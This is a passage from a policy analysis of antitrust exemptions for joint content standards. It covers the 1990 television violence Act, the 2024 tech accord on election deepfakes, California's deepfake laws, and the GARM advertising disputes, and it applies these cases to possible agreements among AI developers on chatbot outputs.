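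The Senate passed a first version in 1986, but the House did not pass it. When Simon tried again, the American Civil Liberties Union called his bill a "real, albeit indirect, governmental intrusion into the content of television programming", as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported.

In May 1989 the Senate accepted an amendment from Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, that would also have let the industry discuss sexually explicit material and scenes that glorify drug use. The House passed its own bill on violence that August by 399 votes to 18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FIRST OFF* (1989), and negotiators had to reconcile the two. The final Act covers only violence and contains no explanation for the omission of Helms's additions. Even a bill limited to violence had drawn objections, so the negotiators may have wanted to limit the constitutional risk, but this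 is a guess.

If the exemption had covered drug scenes, the networks could have claimed it for a joint guideline on them, even one that might have discouraged a drama arguing for legalisation.

Broadcasters supported the bill without much enthusiasm. The Los Angeles Times reported that they knew Congress might otherwise impose mandatory limits, and that they feared lawsuits from anyone they left out of the talks. Schlegel notes that the networks said they did not need the Act because each had its own standards department. That claim is hard to reconcile with what the industry had told Simon.

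### What the Act allowed

The exemption applied to any "joint discussion, consideration, review, action, or agreement" for the purpose of "developing and disseminating voluntary guidelines" to reduce the negative impact of violence in televised material. It was open to anyone in the television industry, which *47 USC 303c* defines to include networks, producers, stations and the main trade associations. The exemption suspended federal antitrust laws but did not mention state antitrust laws.

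The Act did not define violence but instead limited what companies could do about it. They could write and circulate guidelines, but the text did not mention enforcing them. A new version of the old code, with monitoring and suspensions, would therefore have been hard to defend as "voluntary".

The exemption also excluded any joint action "which results in a boycott of any person" (U.S. Code, 2017). If the guidelines had led the networks to refuse a studio's violent series together, the studio could have sued even if nobody had meant to harm it. It would still have had to show that the refusals resulted from the joint action rather than separate decisions. The Schiff–Banks bill has no such limit on agreements to delay or restrict AI.

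Finally, the exemption protected only what companies did in the three years from 1 December 1990.

### What the industry did with three years

The networks did nothing jointly for two years. In December 1992, under pressure from Simon, ABC, CBS and NBC announced common standards. These ruled out violence that was glamorous or meant to shock, and restricted "gratuitous" or "excessive" violence, ingenious ways of inflicting pain, and dangerous behaviour that children might copy. Schlegel points out that the standards left "violence" undefined and that each network would judge its own programmes.

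In June 1993 the independent stations' association adopted guidelines and suggested wording for on-air warnings. At the end of the month the three networks and Fox agreed to broadcast warnings before violent programmes, though not before cartoons, sport or news. Fifteen cable channels followed within weeks.

Simon had promised that the Act "simply permits" voluntary standards, "Nothing more. Nothing less." In August 1993 he gave the industry 60 days to start reducing violence or face action by Congress. By then the attorney general had also said what she wanted, and the Association of Independent Television Stations (1993) cited her wishes when it asked the Justice Department for permission to continue. The guidelines were voluntary in that no law required stations to adopt them, but the industry probably would not have written them without the threats. Broadcasters had reason to be wary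 of such pressure, since a judge had ruled against the government in the 1970s over an earlier family viewing policy.

The delay also weakens the claim that antitrust law had been the main obstacle. Violent programmes attracted viewers, so a network that cut them alone could lose its audience to the others. A joint standard would have solved that problem, yet the networks were slow to write one. They apparently feared losing a reliable source of ratings more than they feared a lawsuit. AI developers might likewise ask for an exemption and then not use it where cooperation would reduce their sales.

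### Whether television became less violent

There is little proof that the Act worked. The independent stations' association told the Justice Department that its programme was succeeding, and that all its members and 53 other stations either had adopted its guidelines or had their own policies consistent with them. The count therefore includes stations that may have changed nothing. The association also said that stations were rescheduling programmes, but it gave no figures for how much violence they broadcast.

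Schlegel doubted that the warnings would help, because they did nothing for children who watched alone and might guide them to the most violent programmes. A network could also treat a warning as permission to show something worse.

The National Television Violence Study, which the cable industry funded, provided better measurements, but its first season began after the exemption had expired, so it cannot show whether the 1992 standards reduced violence. It found violence in about 60% of programmes in each of three seasons from 1994 to 1997, so violence remained common and did not fall much afterwards.

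The industry's best-known response, the ratings in the corner of the screen, did not depend on the exemption either. In 1996 Congress required new televisions to contain a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by rating, and threatened to have federal officials arrange a rating system if the industry did not. The industry produced one within a year. Most networks later added letters for violence, sex and language, but NBC refused to use them. Its refusal was a form of competition over a content standard, though parents could find it annoying.

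### Why the exemption lapsed

Congress had set the exemption to end on 1 December 1993 and did not extend it. Two weeks before that date, the independent stations asked the U.S. Department of Justice whether they could keep working together on violence guidelines. The department replied eight weeks after the exemption ended, in its *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994), that it did not intend to challenge them.

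The department's reasoning suggests that the industry had never needed much protection. Each station chose its own programmes, could ignore the guidelines without losing its membership, and did not take part in a boycott. The department compared the guidelines to product safety standards. Parents who are unsure what a programme contains may keep the television off, so reliable information could increase viewing, which counts as a benefit to competition. The department also said that the 1982 case did not prohibit this kind of activity.

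In the letter, the department reserved the right to sue if the programme turned out to harm competition, and the letter could not bind a private plaintiff. But it made renewing the Act much less urgent.

An expiry date is a useful limit on a content exemption because the political demand behind it may pass, while companies that benefit from an agreement will want to keep it. A fixed date means those companies must persuade Congress to renew the exemption, rather than the public having to seek repeal of a law most people have forgotten. It also puts some pressure on companies to act, though in this case most of the activity came in the final year.

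The 1990 Act protected conduct only within its three years and did not address continued use of guidelines written in that time, which is why the stations needed a letter. The 2015 cybersecurity act handles this better by continuing to protect exchanges that companies made before it expired. But it also shows the main risk of an expiry date, because it lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 during a dispute over government spending that had little to do with cybersecurity. Such a gap is tolerable for guidelines on gore but could be serious for urgent warnings about weapons. Congress could therefore set an early expiry date for any clause about content and a later one, or none, for the exchange of technical warnings.

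### Attempts to revive and widen it

Later proposals covered more than television violence. H.R. 1510, a bill in the 105th U.S. Congress (1997–98), included findings critical of "sex, violence, and vulgarity" on television. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, Senators Sam Brownback and Orrin Hatch proposed to exempt content guidelines across the entertainment industry, including films, music and video games. The Senate accepted their plan 98–0 as part of a juvenile crime bill, but the bill stalled and the exemption never became law.

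Unlike the 1990 Act, the plan let companies enforce their guidelines as well as write them. There was a case for enforcement, since the industry's ratings meant little if shops ignored them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 106-1048* (2001) records evidence from an FTC survey in which unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 were able to buy recordings labelled as explicit, and games rated for adults, 85% of the time.

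Enforcement raised the problem of boycotts again. Hatch explained at the hearing that the ban on boycotts did not apply to one of the plan's two exemptions, because he thought effective enforcement required "a limited group boycott". Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the FTC, warned that record companies annoyed by a shop that sold CDs too cheaply could cut it off and claim that it had ignored the age ratings. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the ratings were the real reason. The Justice Department also warned that a group of producers could refuse to supply shops that sold the work of producers outside the group.

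Pitofsky thought the exemption unnecessary and knew of no company that had declined to adopt a rating system because of antitrust law. Hatch said that some in the industry had raised their antitrust fears "with glee". Pitofsky preferred that an industry submit a specific scheme to his agency for an opinion, because an exemption written in advance could easily cover too much. But he conceded that a narrow exemption would probably do no harm and might reassure nervous companies.

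### Applying the 1990 terms to AI

Congress could write a similar clause for AI. It might let developers write and publish voluntary guidelines on how chatbots respond to users who talk about suicide. The clause might also exclude any joint action that results in a boycott, and expire after three years. This would be much safer than adding "harmful content" to the Schiff–Banks bill, because that bill's list also applies to joint delays.

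It would still carry more risk than the television Act did. In 1990 a viewer who disliked the networks' standards could rent a film or watch cable. Chatbot users have fewer alternatives, and a developer can apply a written guideline to every conversation at once.

Results would be easier to measure for AI than for television. Before an AI exemption began, an independent tester could run a fixed set of simulated conversations with each model and record the dangerous answers and needless refusals. Repeating the test shortly before the exemption expired would give Congress the comparison it lacked in 1993. The tester would also need to include developers that had not adopted the guidelines, because models may improve for other reasons.

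## The 2024 accord on deceptive AI content in elections

AI companies have already made a joint promise about content that is often lawful, without an antitrust exemption. Twenty technology companies announced a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. In *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024), they promised to act against AI fakes that could mislead voters. Like the television Act, the accord had a time limit.

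### What the companies promised

The first signatories included developers of general models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft), developers of image and voice generators (Stability AI and ElevenLabs) and social platforms (TikTok, Snap and X), according to the list in Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. The Munich Security Conference's later list adds seven companies, including GitHub and Intuit, for a total of 27. Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, is on neither list.

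The accord covers realistic AI-made recordings and pictures that mislead people about what candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" look like, sound like or did. It also covers such content when it gives voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The definition excludes written text, so it would not have covered a chatbot that typed the wrong polling date. Nor does it cover fakes made with ordinary editing software, although the companies acknowledged that these can do the same damage. The companies also excluded research demonstrations and models intended mainly for business customers.

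The signatories made eight commitments. They would develop technology to identify AI content, assess their models for election risks, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms, and seek to "appropriately address" what they found. They would also share good practice with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts, and support efforts to educate the public.

The accord did not require any company to refuse or remove anything. Each would act "in line with their own policies and practices", and platforms would take care to protect satire and political expression. In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the accord was not meant "to impose a straitjacket on everybody". They thought the vague wording had probably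 helped attract such different companies, including X, whose owner Elon Musk had cut its moderation teams.

### Shared marks and separate rules

The companies cooperated most closely on provenance marks, which record where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. An image generator that follows it attaches signed data to each picture, and a platform that reads the same format can label the picture as AI-made. On LinkedIn, for example, users can click a "Cr" icon to see a file's history. Watermarks serve a similar purpose but hide a signal in the picture or sound itself. Detection software looks for these signals or estimates from the content alone whether a model produced it.

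A common format is useful because the company that generates an image is often not the one that displays it. OpenAI added C2PA data to images from its DALL·E 3 generator in 2024, and TikTok began reading such data in May of that year. TikTok could then label an OpenAI image without controlling what OpenAI's model generated. A court would probably treat the shared format as an ordinary technical standard and apply the rule of reason. The standard would become more restrictive if platforms agreed to reject every unmarked image, because that would shut out small developers and photographers with older cameras.

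The companies' progress updates from September 2024 show that they kept separate rules on what to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited using their products for political campaigning. ElevenLabs banned political advertising and the impersonation of candidates. Google restricted its AI products' answers to election questions. LinkedIn allowed a realistic fake of a person if the poster clearly disclosed it, and Meta let political advertisers use realistic AI images if they disclosed them. Several of these rules are similar, but companies may lawfully arrive at similar rules independently. A campaign that wanted help with a speech could still look for a developer with a different policy.

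### What the signatories did

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Companies had three chances to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, the accord's website and a request from the center. About 85% gave Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 replied to the center. Across the three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded every time.

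The center also rated each company on each commitment, using the company's best result from the three reports. Google met all eight commitments, Microsoft met six, and NetApp, a data storage company that submitted nothing, met none (Brennan Center, 2025). These ratings reflect how well companies reported as much as what they did, so a company that did good work but submitted no reports would have scored badly. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the center accepted the companies' claims as true, and that 65.5% of its "not met" ratings came from missing reports.

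The accord's website carries updates from 14 companies, ten of which mention work with C2PA. Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, and TikTok said that more than 37 million creators had used its tool for labelling AI content. The updates show that the companies were active, especially on shared technology. But no company reported in its update how many deceptive election fakes it had removed or missed, so the updates can't be used to measure how much deception the companies prevented.

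### The 2024 elections and the end of the accord

People had used AI to interfere in elections before the accord. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) describes calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's January primary. It also mentions fake audio in which a leading Slovak candidate seemed to claim he would rig the September 2023 election.

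The worst fears about AI in the 2024 elections did not come true. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election, though it argued that AI was already "eroding the information ecosystem". A fake can also change some votes without changing the result. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gives AI laboratories and public policy some of the credit for avoiding the worst. How much the accord contributed is unknown, because many signatories had announced safeguards before they signed and nobody can observe the same elections without the accord.

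The companies committed themselves only "through 2024", so the accord's terms did not cover the US midterms of November 2026. The Munich Security Conference held a round table on the accord and the future of AI and elections in February 2025, but its account of the event does not mention an extension. Companies could keep the same policies for the midterms, but the accord no longer committed them to do so.

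### Why the accord was a poor target for an antitrust suit

A plaintiff would have struggled to show that the accord restrained trade, mainly because each company chose its own rules. If OpenAI refused to imitate a candidate and another developer agreed to, neither broke the accord. The customer still had a choice, so it would have been hard to prove an injury from reduced competition.

The accord's vague wording gave its signatories less protection against antitrust claims. A promise to address content "appropriately" is hard to enforce, but companies can privately agree on something more precise. If a plaintiff found e-mails showing that the signatories had agreed to reject the same political advertisements, it could use them as evidence.

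The accord's weak enforcement also lowered the antitrust risk. Unlike the broadcasters' code in the 1982 case, the accord had no seal of approval to withdraw and no penalty for ignoring it. The Brennan Center (2024) criticised the pledges as "entirely unenforceable", which made them less useful to voters but would help any signatory defend an antitrust suit.

The center wants future accords to have independent audits and detailed reporting rules. This need not create much antitrust risk if auditors check whether each company follows its own published policy. The risk would rise if they checked whether every company refused the same content, because the accord would then work more like the broadcasters' code.

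The accord is fairly good evidence that companies can cooperate on provenance and detection without an antitrust exemption. The companies did not try to agree on common refusals, so the accord is not evidence that they could do so safely.

### How a court treated California's definitions

California tried to define deceptive election content by law. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement that he labelled as parody. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges.

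One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. It covered fakes of candidates that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and some fakes of election officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Almost anyone who received such a fake could sue. Satirists could avoid liability only by adding a disclaimer, which had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen.

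Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in dealing with them. But he found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. He also found that it favoured some viewpoints, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. He wrote that the disclaimer "would kill the joke". His order stops California from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs.

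Mendez also found the law too vague. He imagined an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders. Some voters would like the candidate more and others less, so nobody could say in advance whether the video would harm her prospects. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody that led to the lawsuit broke the law, the lawyer would not take a position.

The judge suggested several narrower laws, including one that would cover only demonstrably false statements of fact, such as those about the time, date, place or manner of voting. The judge did not rule that such a law would survive a legal challenge, but it closely matches the second part of the Munich definition.

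The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election. Mendez ruled against it on the separate ground that it conflicted with Section 230's protection for platforms (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025), so the ruling is little help in deciding how to define deception. California appealed in September 2025, and the institute still listed the case as open in August 2026.

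An antitrust exemption would not ban speech, so Mendez's decision does not settle whether Congress could pass one for election content. His reasoning about vagueness is still relevant, because a court would have to decide what "deceptive" covered before it could exempt an agreement about such content, and a company's lawyer would have to predict that decision.

### Three possible clauses

Congress could write an antitrust exemption that excludes election content, covers only false information about voting procedures, or covers all deceptive election content.

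| AI-generated content | No election clause | Voting procedures only | All deceptive election content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake election official gives the wrong polling date | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A cloned candidate's voice tells supporters to stay at home | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered |
| A fake recording of a candidate planning to rig the vote | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
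| A parody that some viewers believe | Not covered | Not covered | Uncertain |

If Congress left out an election clause, companies could still share provenance tools and warnings under ordinary antitrust law, as they did in 2024, so the loss would probably be small. It would be largest in the last days of a campaign, when a platform that finds a fake announcement about polling places needs to warn others quickly and a cautious lawyer might delay the warning.

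A clause on voting procedures would deal with that case, and companies could check most claims against official records. It should cover text as well as images and sound, because people ask chatbots how to register. A court may change the rules on postal ballots a week before an election, making a previously accurate statement false. The clause would therefore need to protect companies that relied in good faith on the latest official notice.

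The New Hampshire calls are harder to cover. The caller, imitating Biden, urged Democrats to save their votes for November, which was bad advice but arguably not a false statement about when or how to vote. Congress could add impersonating a candidate or official to discourage voting to the definition. That would cover the calls, but it might also cover a comedian's impression of a politician complaining about elections.

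Even a narrow definition does not justify every kind of agreement. Developers could share examples of false polling dates without agreeing to make their chatbots refuse all questions about voting. OpenAI sent users who asked about registration to official websites, but another company might build a reliable voter guide. A clause that protected only information sharing would leave companies free to take either approach.

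Supporters of the broadest clause can point to the Slovak recording. A fake confession of election-rigging could do more harm than a wrong polling date, and one developer's refusal to make it achieves little if a rival will. This supports common rules, but they would not bind a company that stayed out, as Midjourney did in 2024, or someone running an open-weight model on a private computer.

But the broadest clause would also let developers decide together which parodies are too convincing and which disputed claims about a candidate are deceptive. The developers have a stake in those decisions because candidates now campaign on how strictly to regulate AI. A joint rule could keep material about those candidates out of every leading model.

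## GARM and the challenge to shared advertising standards

The companies in the Munich accord each kept their own rules about content, but advertisers and their agencies in the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) shared a definition of content that no advertisement should fund. A congressional committee, the social network X and the FTC each accused participants of making an illegal agreement. No court has decided whether they made one, but these disputes are the closest recent American test of joint standards for lawful content.

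### How the brand safety floor worked

Software auctions much of the internet's advertising space in the milliseconds a page takes to load. An advertiser may not know which page its money will support, and its logo could appear beside a terrorist recruiting video. Large advertisers usually leave the buying to an agency, which uses lists of sites and subjects to include or avoid.

In 2018 the six largest agency groups (WPP, Publicis, Omnicom, Interpublic, Dentsu and Havas) wrote a common standard through a bureau in their trade association. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) describes the standard's two parts. The Brand Safety Floor listed, by category, the content that was "not appropriate for any advertising support". The Brand Suitability Framework graded other content in those categories as low, medium or high risk, and each advertiser chose how much risk to accept.

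The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association for companies that buy advertising, created GARM in June 2019, three months after the Christchurch attack. The founders included Mars, Mastercard, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). The six agency groups also joined, as did large platforms including Twitter (now X). In September 2020 GARM released its own version of the floor and framework, with much the same categories. These ranged from terrorism and online piracy to profanity and "Debated Sensitive Social Issues".

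Without a shared vocabulary, two platforms may define graphic violence differently, so an advertiser cannot easily compare them and every agency has to negotiate its own terms with each platform. The framework solved this problem while leaving advertisers free to choose what to buy. The floor was more restrictive because it marked some content as unfit for every advertiser.

### Debated issues and misinformation

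Few people objected to keeping advertisements away from terrorism and piracy, but two political categories were disputed. Early versions of the floor excluded "insensitive, irresponsible and harmful treatment of debated social issues" that demeaned a group or stirred up conflict. In July 2020 the agencies' bureau circulated slides proposing to expand the floor and the high-risk definitions. The slides named abortion, gun control, immigration reform, universal healthcare and the Green New Deal.

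The FTC alleges that the agencies wanted to withhold money from publishers with disfavoured views. A list of subjects does not prove this, because an advertiser may want to avoid an angry article about abortion whichever side the writer takes.

The evidence about misinformation, which GARM added to the floor in June 2022, is more damaging. In November 2021 GARM's head had suggested covering "willfully misleading" content. He told a WPP executive that somebody had cited the conservative website Breitbart, and how it "may use facts selectively to mislead", as an example of why a change was needed. GARM adopted the suggestion. Most partisan publications select their facts, so it is hard to defend the definition as neutral when its drafters had one such publication in mind.

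The agencies' size made a common rule powerful. In 2023 the six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in US media billings, or 52%. If the six were equally large and a website's revenue followed the market, the site would lose about 9% of its revenue if one group excluded it and 52% if all six did. The FTC also alleges, without giving figures, that conservative publishers' advertising sales fell dramatically when GARM added the category. The timing alone would not prove that the floor caused the decline.

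### The House report and GARM's closure

The House Judiciary Committee began investigating GARM in 2023, while also examining climate alliances among investors. On 10 July 2024 its staff published *GARM's Harm*, which concluded that GARM's coordination was "likely illegal under the antitrust laws". The committee could demand and publish documents, but it could not decide whether anyone had broken the law. It has since questioned AI companies about censorship.

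X sued on 6 August, and GARM dissolved three days later, before any judge had considered the claims against it. The WFA said the allegations had drained GARM's resources. Four days after the closure, WPP told business partners that it would continue to follow GARM's standards.

### X's suit against its customers

X accused the WFA and advertisers including Mars, CVS Health and Colgate-Palmolive of conspiring to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. The advertisers had left the platform or cut their spending after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and loosened its moderation. X later added other defendants, including Nestlé, Lego and Tyson Foods.

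Judge Jane Boyle of the federal court in Dallas dismissed X's suit on 26 March 2026 (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). She held that X had not alleged antitrust injury, which a private plaintiff must show.

Boyle started from the rule that antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors. The typical antitrust injury is higher prices or lower output. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, she wrote that a company that loses customers to a rival has suffered from competition itself. The question was therefore whether X's consumers, here the advertisers, had been harmed. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented Tyson, quotes her conclusion that X complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X".

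X had also said that the boycott reduced its revenue and forced it to cut prices. Boyle did not think this was enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). Lower prices benefit customers. The case might have looked different if a competing platform had organised the boycott to get rid of X. But X had not alleged that a rival could "corner the supply market" for online advertising space, in Boyle's words, quoted in LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026).

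The word "collectively" is the difficult part of her reasoning. If Mars decides on its own that X is a bad place to advertise and leaves, X has lost a sale in ordinary competition, but if Mars and its competitors agree to leave together, X may have lost advertising that some of them would otherwise have bought.

### The appeal

Boyle dismissed X's case with prejudice, which prevents a plaintiff from filing the same claim again but not from appealing, and X appealed to the Fifth Circuit. The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors* wrongly reported that she had denied X the right to appeal.

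On 29 July X settled with the WFA, which agreed not to bring back GARM or set up anything similar. Engadget wrote that X had dismissed its claims, but X continued its case against the advertisers. In early August it filed a brief asking the Fifth Circuit to revive the suit (Koenig 2026, *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ. To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*). The Justice Department filed its own brief days later, arguing that Boyle had misjudged antitrust injury (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). The advertisers answered that X was suing only because it had lost customers to competitors (Perlman 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The appeal was still undecided in early November.

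Some of the criticism comes from people with no stake in X, including the American Antitrust Institute, which generally favours strong enforcement and filed a brief supporting neither side. *AAI urges Fifth Circuit to clarify antitrust injury doctrine* argues that Boyle combined two separate questions. To decide whether there is antitrust injury, a court should assume that the alleged conduct was illegal and ask whether the plaintiff's loss came from whatever made it illegal. Whether the conduct reduced competition is a question about the violation itself. X claimed that it lost revenue because a group of powerful buyers jointly cut it off, which the institute considers the right kind of loss. The institute takes no position on whether the boycott harmed competition, so X could win on antitrust injury and still lose the case.

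In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, Yun (2026) supports X more directly. He disputes that the victim of a boycott must show that one of its own competitors took part. The lawyers in the 1990 *Trial Lawyers* case harmed their customer, the city that paid them, rather than a rival. This is a strong objection, so Boyle's decision is an uncertain precedent for anyone planning a joint refusal.

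### The FTC's case against the agencies

On 15 April 2026, about three weeks after Boyle's decision, the FTC and eight states sued three of the agency groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC had been investigating the industry for almost a year. According to Columbia Gorge News, it sent demands to 17 companies in May 2025, asking whether advertisers or agencies had illegally agreed to use certain lists that rated publishers.

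X had complained as a supplier that lost sales, while the FTC built its case around the agencies' clients. Agencies can compete for clients by finding a better balance between safety, reach and cost. An agency with a very cautious exclusion list protects a client's reputation but reaches fewer people and may pay more for ad space. A rival could win that client with a more precise list. The FTC alleges that the agencies ended this competition when they agreed on a common brand-safety floor, because each knew that its rivals would impose the same limits. As a government enforcer, the FTC also did not have to prove antitrust injury.

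The agencies' own statements supported the FTC's case. An official of their trade association said that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". GARM's head joked to agency executives in 2021 that the first rule of Fight Club was not to talk about Fight Club. The FTC also found signs that the agencies would otherwise have competed. When WPP published a guide to brand safety, Publicis planned its own with "a lot more action", and one executive wanted to share it only with clients so that competitors would not see it.

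At a trial, the agencies could have pointed out that advertisers, the supposed victims, had founded GARM and wanted the agencies in it. They could also have noted that the floor was public and that common definitions save money. Much of the evidence shows executives discussing a standard but does not prove that every agency refused to buy ad space that fell below it when a client asked. But WPP had written in June 2020 that agencies must continue to observe the floor even while advertisers chose their own level of risk. No court weighed this evidence, because all three companies had agreed to settle by the time the FTC filed its complaint.

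### What the agencies agreed to

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) sets the terms for WPP's media-buying business. WPP may not agree with another agency to restrict business with a publisher because of its news or its political or social commentary. It also may not steer clients' money on any of three "Covered Bases":

- political or ideological viewpoints, including views about whether contested reporting is true
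- a publisher's adherence to journalistic standards that a third party has set
- a commitment to diversity, equity or inclusion

These terms go well beyond the alleged violation. The FTC accused WPP of agreeing with competitors, but the order also prevents WPP from keeping a political exclusion list of its own. Antitrust law would rarely stop a single company from keeping one. A company can accept such a limit in a settlement even if a court would not have imposed it after a trial.

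WPP may still use a political list if a client expressly asks for one, but it cannot offer that list to another client. It must report how many times publishers appear on these lists, which may discourage some clients from asking. A monitor employed by WPP will check compliance for five years, and the order lasts for ten.

The order does not treat fraudulent content as a political viewpoint, so WPP can exclude a site that sells fake medicines. It could probably also exclude a site that publishes a false polling date to deceive voters. But the order counts disputes about "politically or ideologically contested facts" as viewpoints, which would include a claim that somebody stole the last election. The FTC thus distinguished between kinds of misinformation that GARM's floor had not separated, although people can disagree about which facts are contested.

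WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Publicis and Dentsu agreed to separate orders, and Havas settled in June. The commission voted 1–0 to approve the April complaint and orders, with Commissioner Mark Meador recused. A federal judge still had to approve the orders when the FTC announced them, and public accounts do not confirm that the judge did. Such settlements indicate what the current FTC will pursue, but they are poor evidence of what the law forbids, because a company may settle simply to end an expensive dispute with a government whose approval it may need later.

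### Related suits and orders

The FTC had already obtained similar terms through a merger. When Omnicom bought Interpublic in 2025, it accepted an order barring it from steering advertising by political viewpoint.

Rumble, a video platform popular with conservatives, sued over GARM at about the same time as X. Boyle dismissed that case too, agreeing with the defendants that it had "nothing to do with Texas", according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*. Her reasons had little to do with boycotts, and the dismissal was without prejudice, so Rumble could file again in a suitable court.

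Organisations that criticise publishers have sued the FTC. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements beside extremist posts on X. The judge thought the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has also sued the FTC on free-speech grounds. These cases concern what the government may do to a critic and do not decide whether advertising agencies may agree to use the critic's ratings.

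### Which dispute AI developers resemble

If the leading AI developers agreed that their chatbots would not produce certain lawful political content, they would have more in common with the agencies than with the advertisers.

| | X's suit | The FTC's complaint | An agreement on chatbot outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allegedly agreed | Advertisers, as buyers | Agencies, as sellers of a service | Developers, as sellers of a service |
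| What they restricted | Their own spending | Space they would buy for clients | Answers their customers can get |
| Who is harmed first | A supplier | Clients | Customers |
| Outcome | Dismissed, under appeal | Settled without a trial | No court has tested one |

Developers now compete over which questions their chatbots will answer, which is part of a chatbot's quality. One sells a cautious model to schools, and another advertises a model with fewer restrictions. If developers agreed to refuse the same requests, each would know that no rival could win over its dissatisfied customers. The FTC alleges the same effect among the advertising agencies.

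The Supreme Court ruled on an agreement of this sort in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), which the FTC cites in its complaint. Dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, who used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued insurers might misread an X-ray and deny patients proper care. The Court applied the rule of reason and still held the refusal illegal, because the dentists had taken away a service customers wanted and offered no convincing benefit to competition.

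A case against AI developers might be stronger than the case against the agencies, because the agencies could reply that their clients had helped write the standard, while most people who pay for a chatbot have never asked for industry-wide rules. Boyle's reasoning would also give developers less protection than it gave the advertisers. A subscriber who gets a worse product because of an agreement is the kind of consumer she thought antitrust law should protect, though the subscriber would still have to prove that the product was worse.

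Her reasoning also would not necessarily help where developers act against another developer. The three cloud providers in the earlier example, which refuse to host a start-up's model, might well sell models of their own. The start-up could then allege that competitors had organised the refusal and stood to gain from it, which was the fact missing from X's complaint.

Developers' position would be closer to the advertisers' if they acted as buyers, for example by jointly refusing to license training data from a publisher whose articles they considered racist. Like X, the publisher would be a supplier that had lost customers, and under Boyle's decision it might have no federal antitrust claim. If the Fifth Circuit reverses her decision, developers will lose that protection.

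### Whether values protect a boycott

GARM's members could say that they were keeping money away from harmful material, and AI developers would make a similar argument about harmful outputs. The Constitution protects some boycotts organised on principle. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants. Their demands included desegregated public facilities and the hiring of Black police officers. The merchants sued and won about $1.25 million in state court. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the Supreme Court set aside that judgment and held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott.

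The defence lawyers in *Trial Lawyers* tried the same argument eight years later. The higher fees they demanded might also have produced a better defence for poor people accused of crimes, which is a constitutional right. The Supreme Court did not doubt that this aim was worthy, but held that the lawyers differed from the residents of Claiborne County because they sought an economic advantage for themselves. The residents had wanted equal treatment from their government and local businesses, and were not selling anything.

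A federal appeals court had already applied a similar distinction in *Missouri v. National Organization for Women* (1980), when it held that the Sherman Act did not cover a campaign to keep conventions out of states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri's hotels lost a good deal of business, but the campaign's organisers did not compete with them and were seeking a constitutional amendment.

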